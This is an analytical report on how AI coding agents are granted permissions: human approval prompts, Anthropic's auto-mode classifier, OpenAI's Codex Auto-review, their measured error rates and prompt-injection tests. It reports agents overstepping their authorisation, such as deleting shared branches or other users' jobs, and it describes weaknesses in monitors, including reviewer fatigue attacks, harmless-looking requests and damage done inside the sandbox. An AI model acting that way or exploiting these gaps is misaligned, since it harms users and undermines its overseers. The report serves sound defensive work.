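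Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strict policy. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents rarely gave up early, and most of the extra failures came from running out of time or submitting a wrong solution. In two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues studied closely, the agent usually abandoned the blocked route and built the missing tools from source code or looked for substitute data. The typical cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks, including one where the success rate barely changed.

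Much of this loss is predictable. Each task came with a reference solution, which still worked under the strict policy for 50 tasks. The agents' success on those tasks barely changed. On the 32 tasks that were still possible but needed a different solution, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company can therefore replay some finished jobs under a policy before imposing it, to see which ones fail. Telling the agent about the limits in advance may also help, though the experiment didn't test this. Runs that hit a blocked website averaged more than ten refused connections, so some of the effort was probably avoidable.

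The experiment measured how much the restrictions hindered the agent's work, but not how many attacks or accidents they would prevent, so it cannot show whether they are worthwhile. When the policy makes a job impossible for the agent, as it did for seven jobs in the experiment, a company has to change the policy or leave the work to a person. It can let the agent gain permissions during the task, up to a limit set in advance, instead of widening everyone's permissions for one job.

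## Asking a person for permission during the task

The most direct way to widen an agent's permissions for one job is for the agent to stop and ask someone. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, catalogued 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 did this. Only limits on what an agent could reach, such as a sandbox, were more common, at 16. A permission prompt lets the person who knows what the task is for make the decision. But in studies of these prompts, people often approve actions they should refuse.

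### What makes an agent ask

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before running almost any command that could change something, unless a rule allows it. Codex usually asks in fewer situations. According to OpenAI, it works freely inside a sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox.

What triggers a request largely determines how many requests a person has to answer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user. When a second model reviewed those 720 instead, it refused seven. If that model was about right, a person reviewing them would read roughly 100 requests for each one worth refusing.

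Wang and colleagues describe products that use other triggers. The code editor Cursor asks about actions it rates as high-risk, and Microsoft's Agent Framework can have an agent ask when its own confidence is low. An agent that confidently misreads its instructions won't ask, so Microsoft's approach helps only with mistakes the agent has doubts about. RTBAS, a research system, also interrupts people only for risky actions. In controlled tests it stopped every targeted attack and made the agent only 2% less useful, but Wang and colleagues found no product that had adopted it.

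### What the person sees

Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that Claude Code shows before running a project's tests. The prompt contains a short description, "Run the test suite", followed by the command, `npm test`, and the possible answers.

The agent writes the description of the command, so a user who reads only the description is relying on the agent's own account of what it is about to do. Many users don't know shell commands well enough to check the description against the command. Some products show even less, such as ChatGPT's Actions feature and the general-purpose agent Manus, which by default give almost no context when they ask whether to allow an action.

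Some permission requests come with better displays. Claude Code shows a proposed file edit as a comparison of the old and new text, and Google's Gemini CLI explains why a request for wider permissions is risky. But Wang and colleagues found that the most informative displays accompany rarer requests, such as approving a whole plan. The more frequent prompts to approve a single command usually show one line of text.

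### The possible answers

The answers differ mainly in how long they last. These are the answers Claude Code offers for `npm test`, plus one it offers only when the agent wants to edit a file.

| Answer | What it permits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | This command | Once |
| Yes, and don't ask again | Any command that starts with `npm test` | Indefinitely, in this repository |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | This command, then whatever a second model lets through | Until someone changes the mode |
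| Yes, for the session (file edits only) | Further file edits | Until the session ends |
| No | Nothing, and the agent stops | – |
| No, with a comment | Nothing, but the agent reads the comment and carries on | – |

Refusing with a reason takes the user a few words and lets the work continue, so designers should make it as easy as approving. Until a recent version, if a user pressed Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a file edit, Claude Code discarded the comment and approved such edits for the rest of the session. A user writing an objection could have granted a broad permission by accident.

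Companies that build their own applications on Claude can offer more choices. Anthropic suggests letting people block an action and propose an alternative, or change it before it runs, for example by restricting a file path. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six responses besides allowing and denying: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Narrowing would be especially useful. If an agent asks for full control of a database but only needs to read it, a person who can only answer yes or no must either block the task or grant far too much access.

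In the April 2026 survey, the most common options for answering a permission request were yes and no, with a way to remember the choice. Only Cursor's administrator policy and the open-source agent OpenClaw had a way to narrow an agent's permissions again.

### If nobody answers

An agent that needs permission can wait for an answer. In an application built on Claude, a request can stay open indefinitely, or the program can save the session, shut down and resume when the answer arrives. The program can also notify someone by email or chat. Waiting is safe, but an agent that asks a question at midnight may get nothing done before morning.

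When a developer runs Claude Code unattended from a script, it starts in Manual mode by default and refuses any action that would need approval. To permit these actions, the developer has to write allow rules beforehand, supply a program that answers the requests, or choose another mode.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal, even in auto mode, when it recognises a command that would erase the user's home folder. The prompt has a two-minute countdown, which the user can stop by pressing any key. If nobody responds, Claude Code blocks the command and gives the agent instructions on what to do instead. After three such prompts time out in one session, it blocks further commands of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message.

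The system therefore doesn't act if the person doesn't answer, whereas at step 6 of the ten-step scale from 1978, it acts unless the person objects in time. Acting without an answer can be right against a missile, when doing nothing may be the worst choice. A deletion can almost always wait and may do permanent damage, so treating silence as refusal is the better default.

### The test with 1,053 people

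In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment so far on how well people answer permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

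The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by only one, or by neither.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

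The model let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of those, about 5%. If both had reviewed every command and either could have stopped it, they would have caught 943, six more than the model alone. On this evidence, asking a person to approve every command an automated reviewer has already passed adds very little protection.

People also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17% of those that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the model's refusal rate stayed flat.

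Because of the test setting, these numbers are only a limited guide to how a company's own staff would behave. The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the test environment. Some may have realised this and clicked yes, in which case 13.6% is too low for developers protecting their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual.

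The decline over a session is also uncertain because Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, or how many testers got past 50 prompts. Testers who clicked quickly may have reached more prompts, and they may have been careless from the start.

The experiment also measured only responses to dangerous commands. A reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%, so a fair comparison needs to include how often the testers and the model each refuse harmless commands. In addition, Anthropic was arguing for a new default when it published these results. Still, to match the model, developers on their own projects would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did. I would not expect ownership alone to make that much difference.

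### Why people miss dangerous commands

People pay less attention when they have to approve many requests. This approval fatigue may explain much of the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start, when they had seen few prompts.

One reason may be that people check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The number of defects they caught varied widely between tasks, while their confidence stayed the same. Rest breaks would not fix this, because the participants were already making an effort and did not know it was insufficient.

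Warning people about the dangers may not help much either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers, most of whom were very concerned about leaked secrets and unsafe commands. About 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. These developers' odds of approving actions without close review were 2.76 times those of the others, even after adjusting for how much each person used agents. Developers in safety-critical work also reported less careful approval for six of seven types of action. The data are self-reported, and a survey can't show that awareness causes carelessness, but the results don't suggest that informed developers will read every prompt.

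People can do much better than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who relied on ordinary prompts approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task, so they refused about 60%. The two experiments used different tasks and actions, and the wide gap between their results is a reason not to assume that people catch such actions at a fixed rate.

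Another group in that experiment wrote a permission policy first and answered prompts only when the policy called for one. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw. The policy affected which actions they saw, so this does not prove that writing it made them careless. But in the initial sample of 94 people, the policy group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach overall than the group that relied on prompts. Only 16 people in that sample wrote policies, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The result still suggests that rules written in advance do not protect against overreach if they are written badly.

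Attackers can exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. By Anthropic's figures, an attacker who waited until a user had answered 50 prompts would face about a 5% chance of refusal instead of 17%.

### Fewer and larger decisions

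Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, having earlier reported 93%. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this to mean that people scrutinise plans more closely. If so, that would be a good argument for asking them fewer, larger questions.

The two percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because most commands are safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99%. The evidence that people pay little attention comes from the planted commands, not the 97%.

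A user may also reject a plan because of any one of its many steps. If users objected to each step independently 3% of the time, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps, even if they paid no more attention to plans than to single commands. Many rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, since users normally ask for changes to a plan in Claude Code by choosing "No, keep planning".

It is still plausible that developers pay closer attention to plans than to single commands. Plans arrive before the work starts, when the developer is already thinking about the task, and they are in ordinary language. Researchers could test this directly by planting a dangerous step in a plan, as the vendor did with single commands.

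*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a command. A developer who reads a plan carefully may reasonably approve "remove the old test data" and never see that the command names the live database. In Claude Code, the first option for accepting a plan normally also switches the session to auto mode, which leaves most later decisions to a model. Plan approval therefore works best alongside some other check on the individual commands.

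Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. They have shifted from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. This saves effort, but an interruption may come too late.

### What happened when Android began asking

Phones went through a similar change. Until 2015, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept them all or do without the app. Android 6.0, released that year, had apps ask during use for access to sensitive features and data, such as the camera or the user's location. Users could refuse one request and keep the app.

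In *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior*, Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the old permission list when installing an app. In their online survey of 308 people, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Yet people did want to limit what apps could access. For *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar, Hosseini and colleagues (2015) recorded what apps did on the phones of 36 people and then interviewed them. At least 80% would have liked to block at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the requests.

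After the change, people refused some requests. *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs* (Bonné, Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 Android users for six weeks, and the users accepted 84% of requests. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android Permissions* (Cao, Xia, Peddinti and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,719 people and found that they were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they had not expected, which suggests that many used the context to decide.

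Asking for permission while people were using an app seems to have been an improvement, because they could connect a request to what they were doing and could refuse it without losing the app. But these studies measured different things, so they don't give a clean before-and-after comparison, and a refusal is not necessarily a good decision.

Android also asks far less often, usually once for each kind of access an app wants, while a coding agent in Manual mode may ask dozens of times during one task. The Android results therefore support asking at the moment of need, but they don't support asking about every command.

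Cao and colleagues found that people refused apps' permission requests about half as often when the app explained them. Some explanations were surely helpful, but they were written by developers who wanted people to agree. An agent's description of its own command has the same weakness, because it comes from the party requesting approval.

Asking only once is also risky, because an app that gets the user's location for a good reason may later use it for a bad one. In 2020, Android 11 added an "only this time" option and began withdrawing permissions from apps that people had not used for months. Agent makers could easily do the same with saved rules that allow an action.

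### When a human decision is worth its cost

Suppose each prompt costs $2 of a developer's time and one request in 1,000 would cause serious damage. A thousand prompts then cost $2,000. If developers catch 13.6% of the dangerous requests, the company pays about $14,700 for each accident it prevents. It pays $40,000 at a catch rate of 5% and about $3,300 at 60%. These prices are invented, but they show why prompts can make sense for a customer database, where an accident could cost more than that, and not for a scratch folder. Prompts also prevent accidents for much less money when people actually read them.

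*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents during the work, because nobody can test every sequence of actions beforehand and reviewing the output afterwards misses errors. This is a good reason to have some check during the task, but it does not show that a person should check each command. The results above suggest that people often do this badly.

People have a clearer advantage when the question is what they want. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it. The user would have known at once whether it was the right job, even though a security expert could not have. The agent should have listed the candidates and asked which job the user meant, because a prompt to delete a single job number is easy to approve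 without thinking.

A human decision also makes sense for rare actions that could do great or irreversible harm. Anthropic says auto mode is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, even though its own testers did much worse than the model. The advice is consistent with that result if careful review means that someone who knows the system takes time over one decision. The experiment did not test that kind of review, so a company that relies on it is assuming that it works.

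Relying on a person's approval is safer if the person has information that did not come from the agent. A developer who sees only the agent's description can check it no better than the crew that shot down the Tornado could check the computer's label. For a database deletion, the prompt could show the database's name, the number of records and the date of the last backup, taken directly from the database system. The reviewer also needs enough time to check the request and a way to stop the action.

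A company can test its own permission prompts by repeating Anthropic's method. It could occasionally replace the text of a prompt with a dangerous command, make sure that nothing runs whatever the answer, and count the refusals. If staff approve most of the planted commands, the company should reduce the number of prompts or improve the information in them before relying on human approval as a safeguard.

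## Letting a second model grant or refuse permission

If people approve most of the dangerous commands, a company can have a second model make the routine decisions instead. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic released as a preview in March 2026. In August it became the default for new sessions on most plans, and according to Anthropic's current documentation, terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting changes this. The second model is called a permission classifier because it sorts the agent's proposed actions into those that may run and those that may not.

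### Three tiers of review

The agent in Anthropic's log that deleted shared branches had been asked to "clean up old branches". It listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic describes three tiers that such a command would now go through.

In the first tier, Claude Code checks the action against the user's permission rules and a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. A deletion is not on the list. Auto mode would ignore a user's rule allowing any Python program, since otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier. Narrower allow rules still apply, so a harmful command that matches one can run unreviewed. An optional setting prevents this by sending nearly every shell command to the classifier.

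The second tier lets the agent edit most files inside the project folder without review, because developers can inspect and reverse those edits through version control. Deleting branches on a shared server is not such an edit, so the command goes to the third tier, the classifier. Anthropic designed the classifier to block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

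The classifier decides in up to two stages. First, a fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model reasons about the same material before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so Claude Code spends time on reasoning only when there is some doubt.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic excluded the explanations because an agent trying to finish a job might write that a file is certainly its own, and it did not want such claims to influence the classifier's decision. People who answer permission prompts often rely on this kind of explanation.

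Claude Code also withholds from the classifier the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A separate scan checks this material before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the material looks like an attack. An attack succeeds only if it misleads the agent despite the scan and the resulting action looks acceptable to the classifier, which never read the planted text.

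Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. It caught less overreach when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of its actions. It missed the least overreach when it read only the actions, but then it blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

The chosen design withholds facts that the classifier sometimes needs. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or invented it. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts without relying on the agent's account. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier.

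The user's intent can also get lost when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent sees the first agent's instructions as a user's request, so everything in them seems authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the work before the first agent receives the result.

### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent a reason and tells it to look for a safer approach instead of a way around the block. After a mistaken refusal, the agent therefore often only has to make another attempt. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and a person has to answer permission prompts. Auto mode resumes once the person approves an action.

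This safeguard is now weaker for unattended work. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached either limit. It now blocks the action and lets the agent continue, according to Anthropic's documentation. This keeps a few mistaken refusals from ending a long job, but it also lets an agent keep trying to get around the classifier.

### The error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions by its own employees, on real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and on invented attempts to send data to outsiders.

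| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reversed about 810 of the filter's 850 mistaken blocks, but let through about five more of the 52 overreaching actions. This can still be worthwhile if dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the reasoning stage would let through about one more dangerous action for every 810 mistaken blocks it reversed.

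With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the branch's shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

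The frequency of refusals in daily use doesn't show how well the classifier works. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the technology company Gusto included a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work". But at Anthropic's rate of 0.4% mistaken refusals per harmless action, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of including at least one. To judge the classifier, Gusto would need to know how many of the refusals were correct.

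### Flagged sessions and synthetic attacks

In August, besides the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic published a comparison of real sessions from May and June. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged all of them for review. A model rated any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. It also judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

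Among flagged sessions, harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Because these are percentages of flagged sessions, they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, for example, there would be 6.3 harmful sessions per 10,000 under manual approval and 7.2 under auto mode, which reverses the result. Anthropic's account doesn't give the actual flagging rates.

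People also choose their mode partly based on the work they are doing. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and the comparison is biased against manual approval. The result is consistent with the tester experiment, but it can't show that switching a given session to auto mode would make it safer.

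Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier then missed 7% of all the attacks, down from 12%.

That total includes attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic, so it may overstate the improvement. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old classifier had missed 12% of these attacks too, the new one would miss about 8%, so most of the gain seems to have carried over to unseen attacks.

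Even so, 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, while the 52 real cases came from agents trying to be helpful. A well-meant deletion may be harder to recognise as a problem than an attempt to steal passwords.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar option for Codex, in which another Codex agent reviews approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. This option does not enlarge the sandbox.

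The reviewer has more information than Claude Code's classifier. It typically reads the agent's visible messages and the results of the agent's actions. It can also look up missing facts, although it rarely does. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. The extra information can help the reviewer identify what a command will affect, but also gives a persuasive agent or an attacker more ways to influence the decision.

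Codex stops the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one refused action for a single retry. The reviewer takes that approval into account but can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

Trębacz and colleagues reported in April that Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. It also refused 99.3% of prompt-injection attempts that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. It refused 90.2% of a wider set that included deletions and tampering, though the researchers often agreed that the cases it missed were not serious enough to block. These results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which came from real incidents.

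Auto-review cut the number of times Codex stopped for human approval by a factor of about 200. But OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead or avoid the reviewer. An agent hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

Codex has changed less than Claude Code since August. According to *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026), a release on 5 August introduced safer review defaults for models with strong hacking abilities. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* lists maintenance work on the reviewer from late October to 18 November, but no major change. It also mentions documentation for rules that require fresh human approval of particular commands. According to OpenAI, people using the ChatGPT desktop app still had to turn on Auto-review themselves in September. Anthropic,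 by contrast, announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

### Testing both products against prompt injection

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try prompt injection on both products in July. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times against each model, with and without automated review. The table shows how many attempts succeeded.

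| | With automated review | With permission checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence of how well auto mode works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. The Codex result is more informative, since about 69% fewer attacks succeeded with Auto-review than with full access. But full access also removes the sandbox, so the sandbox may account for some of that difference.

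The test excluded the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The figures therefore apply to the versions tested, under test conditions, and are not a reliable guide to a company's own risk.

### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Vague requests caused far more trouble in independent tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for maintenance work, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that most out-of-scope actions in that test were approved, and that many actions that changed something never reached the classifier.

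Yang and colleagues then gave the same requests to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and to Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files linked to certain tickets, without specifying whose files. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the reviewer approved.

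The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 37%, 31% and 10% of permitted actions, respectively. None blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

A more capable reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, approved 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, while the default model approved 77. OpenAI had found in April that more powerful models were better at judging both risk and what the user wanted, but even a capable model can't apply a limit it doesn't know about. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up.

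Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch, then had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

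The sentence stating the limits helped the agents even more. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with it, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

Real users would probably see smaller gains, because these sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. The high error rates come from requests designed to be ambiguous, so they don't represent everyday work. But the experiment is still a strong reason to write down whose files an agent may delete before relying on either model's judgement.

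Some errors remained because the reviewer lacked information about what a command would affect. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. When several models were tested with the same procedure, reviewers that were given the limits but not the search results approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when the results were included. Withholding results protects Claude Code's classifier from planted text, so Anthropic would have to weigh that protection against these errors. Anthropic could also supply the owner's name from a trusted source, as it already does with information about unsaved work.

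Codex made a different kind of error. In one run with the limits stated, its reviewer rated 30 actions as medium-risk and poorly authorised, yet approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. OpenAI has described a policy in which low-risk actions can go ahead and high-risk ones need enough authorisation from the user. Under such a policy, a reviewer can correctly rate an action as unauthorised and still approve it, so OpenAI would have to change the policy to prevent this.

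### The policy behind each decision

Auto mode also applies a policy that people wrote in advance. The rules are written in ordinary sentences, and Anthropic divides them into hard denials, soft denials and exceptions. A written exception or a user's specific request for the action overrides a soft denial. Asking the agent to "force-push this branch" is specific enough to allow a force-push, but asking it to "clean up the repo" is not.

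The classifier never approves an action that matches a hard denial, even if the user asks for it. The built-in hard denial covers data exfiltration, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service. To do this anyway, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can add their own hard denials.

Rules in ordinary language can cover things that a command pattern can't. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files. An automated count found a matching built-in control for only 16.6% of them, and human checks suggested that even this figure was too high. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns don't inspect.

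A company that uses allow and deny rules decides in advance which actions an agent may take. If it uses a classifier instead, it sets only the criteria in advance, and a model judges during the task whether each action meets them. Those criteria are a binding commitment only if the people using the agent can't change them.

Anthropic's settings enforce this only in part. Developers cannot remove a hard denial that their company has put in managed settings, but they can write exceptions that override its soft denials and can bypass the classifier entirely by switching modes. To forbid a command in every mode, a company needs a managed deny rule, which blocks only the commands it can match.

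The criteria can also change without any decision by the company. In March, Anthropic's default policy listed pushing code directly to the main branch among the actions to block. The current defaults allow it in the repository where the agent is working, unless the branch's name suggests that a push would publish or deploy the code. Companies that use the defaults receive such changes through updates, so they should compare the rules before and after each update.

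Claude Code has a setup command that helps write the criteria. It scans the project and recent sessions, then drafts a list of services the classifier should trust. It takes some of these from commands the agent has already run, so a service the agent contacted by mistake could end up on the list. The user has to accept or reject the whole draft, but can edit individual entries afterwards.

Even with fixed criteria, the classifier's decisions are hard to predict. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's classifier three times, it approved 13, then 10, then 16. Unlike an Aegis doctrine statement, a rule in ordinary language also depends on the model that interprets it. When they gave nine models the same instructions, miss rates on the original requests ranged from 29% to 87%.

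A company that fixes the criteria but lets the reviewing model change has therefore not fully set the autonomy level in advance. Anthropic has replaced the default classifier model once since March. Before relying on a new version, a company could run it several times on a saved set of actions, including harmless ones, for which it knows the right answers, and see which decisions change.

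## Choosing between the two: time, foresight and error

An organisation can divide a system's actions into kinds, such as deleting temporary files or firing at a low-flying missile, and choose for each kind whether to write a rule in advance or decide during operation. Mistakes within a kind should be about equally serious, so "deleting files" is too broad if it covers both a scratch folder and the only copy of a customer's records.

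### Comparing the time available with the time an answer takes

For each kind of action, the choice depends first on whether the system can get a good answer before waiting does harm. If it can't, someone has to decide beforehand whether the system acts or holds back.

A warship's time to respond to a low-flying missile depends largely on the curve of the Earth, which hides low objects from radar. Allowing for the slight bending of radio waves by the air, a missile comes into view at a distance of about 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. A radar at 15 m first detects a missile flying at 5 m when it is about 25 km away. At Mach 3, about 1.03 km per second near the sea, the missile arrives about 24 seconds later.

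The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose the radar needs four seconds to establish a track, and the ship's interceptor also flies at Mach 3 and must hit the missile at least 5 km out. The interceptor must launch within about 15 seconds of the missile appearing, which leaves a person roughly ten seconds to recognise the threat and approve the shot. Even a fully automatic ship would have only about half a second to detect whether its first interceptor had missed before it had to launch a second.

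The modes that Galluch's sailors used in the Aegis simulator included Auto-Special, which would be fast enough, and Semi-Auto, which might not be, especially as the timing began only after someone had ordered the crew to target the track.

A slower missile or a higher radar would leave more time for a live decision. A missile at Mach 0.9 would take about 81 seconds to cover the same 25 km, which gives a trained crew a reasonable chance to approve the shot. An early-warning aircraft at 9,000 m could detect the Mach 3 missile from about 400 km, or six and a half minutes away. Commanders should therefore check whether they can gain more time before they give up on a live decision. Automation can help with this. Deptula (2023), in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, points out that uncrewed aircraft can usually stay over an area longer than crewed ones,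 which gives more time to be sure of a target. There is rarely any hurry against people on foot because, as Scharre notes, a shot can be approved quickly relative to how fast an attacker can run.

The time needed to make a good decision also varies. Scharre recounts an incident from the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, in which the crew of a US F-15E used a missile's camera to steer it towards a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. Nine seconds later, the weapons officer sent the missile into an empty field. The captain of the Vincennes had far longer and still made the wrong decision. The F-15E officer could see the target directly and had a safe way to abort the strike, while the captain depended on reports from a team that had misread its screens.

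Designers can also reduce how much an operator has to decide. C-RAM, a US system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, automatically blocks fire around friendly aircraft. When Scharre described it in 2016, an operator still approved each shot, but only had to confirm that the target was a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft was in the way.

A rushed answer from a person can be worse than none. Scharre gives the example of chess, where a person working with a computer could at that time beat the computer alone. But with only 30 to 60 seconds per move, the person added nothing and could introduce errors. The comparison should therefore use the time people need to answer well, which an organisation can measure in exercises.

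If the radio link to an uncrewed vehicle fails, the vehicle can't receive an answer, so its commander needs a policy for that case. The policy could allow the vehicle to attack only targets that people have already approved, to use limited force in self-defence as well, or to attack any suitable target it finds. Scharre thinks limited self-defence may be worth allowing but sees a much weaker case for attacks on new targets.

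A software agent can usually wait, unless something is already doing damage. Knight Capital's faulty trading software lost an average of about $10 million a minute until engineers stopped it. To limit this kind of damage, stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which are preset rules that halt trading when prices fall too quickly. US regulators turned to them after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% within minutes. On one day in August 2015, circuit breakers tripped more than 1,000 times. A preset rule that stops a system is much easier to justify than one that lets it fire a weapon, because a mistaken halt to trading usually does little harm.

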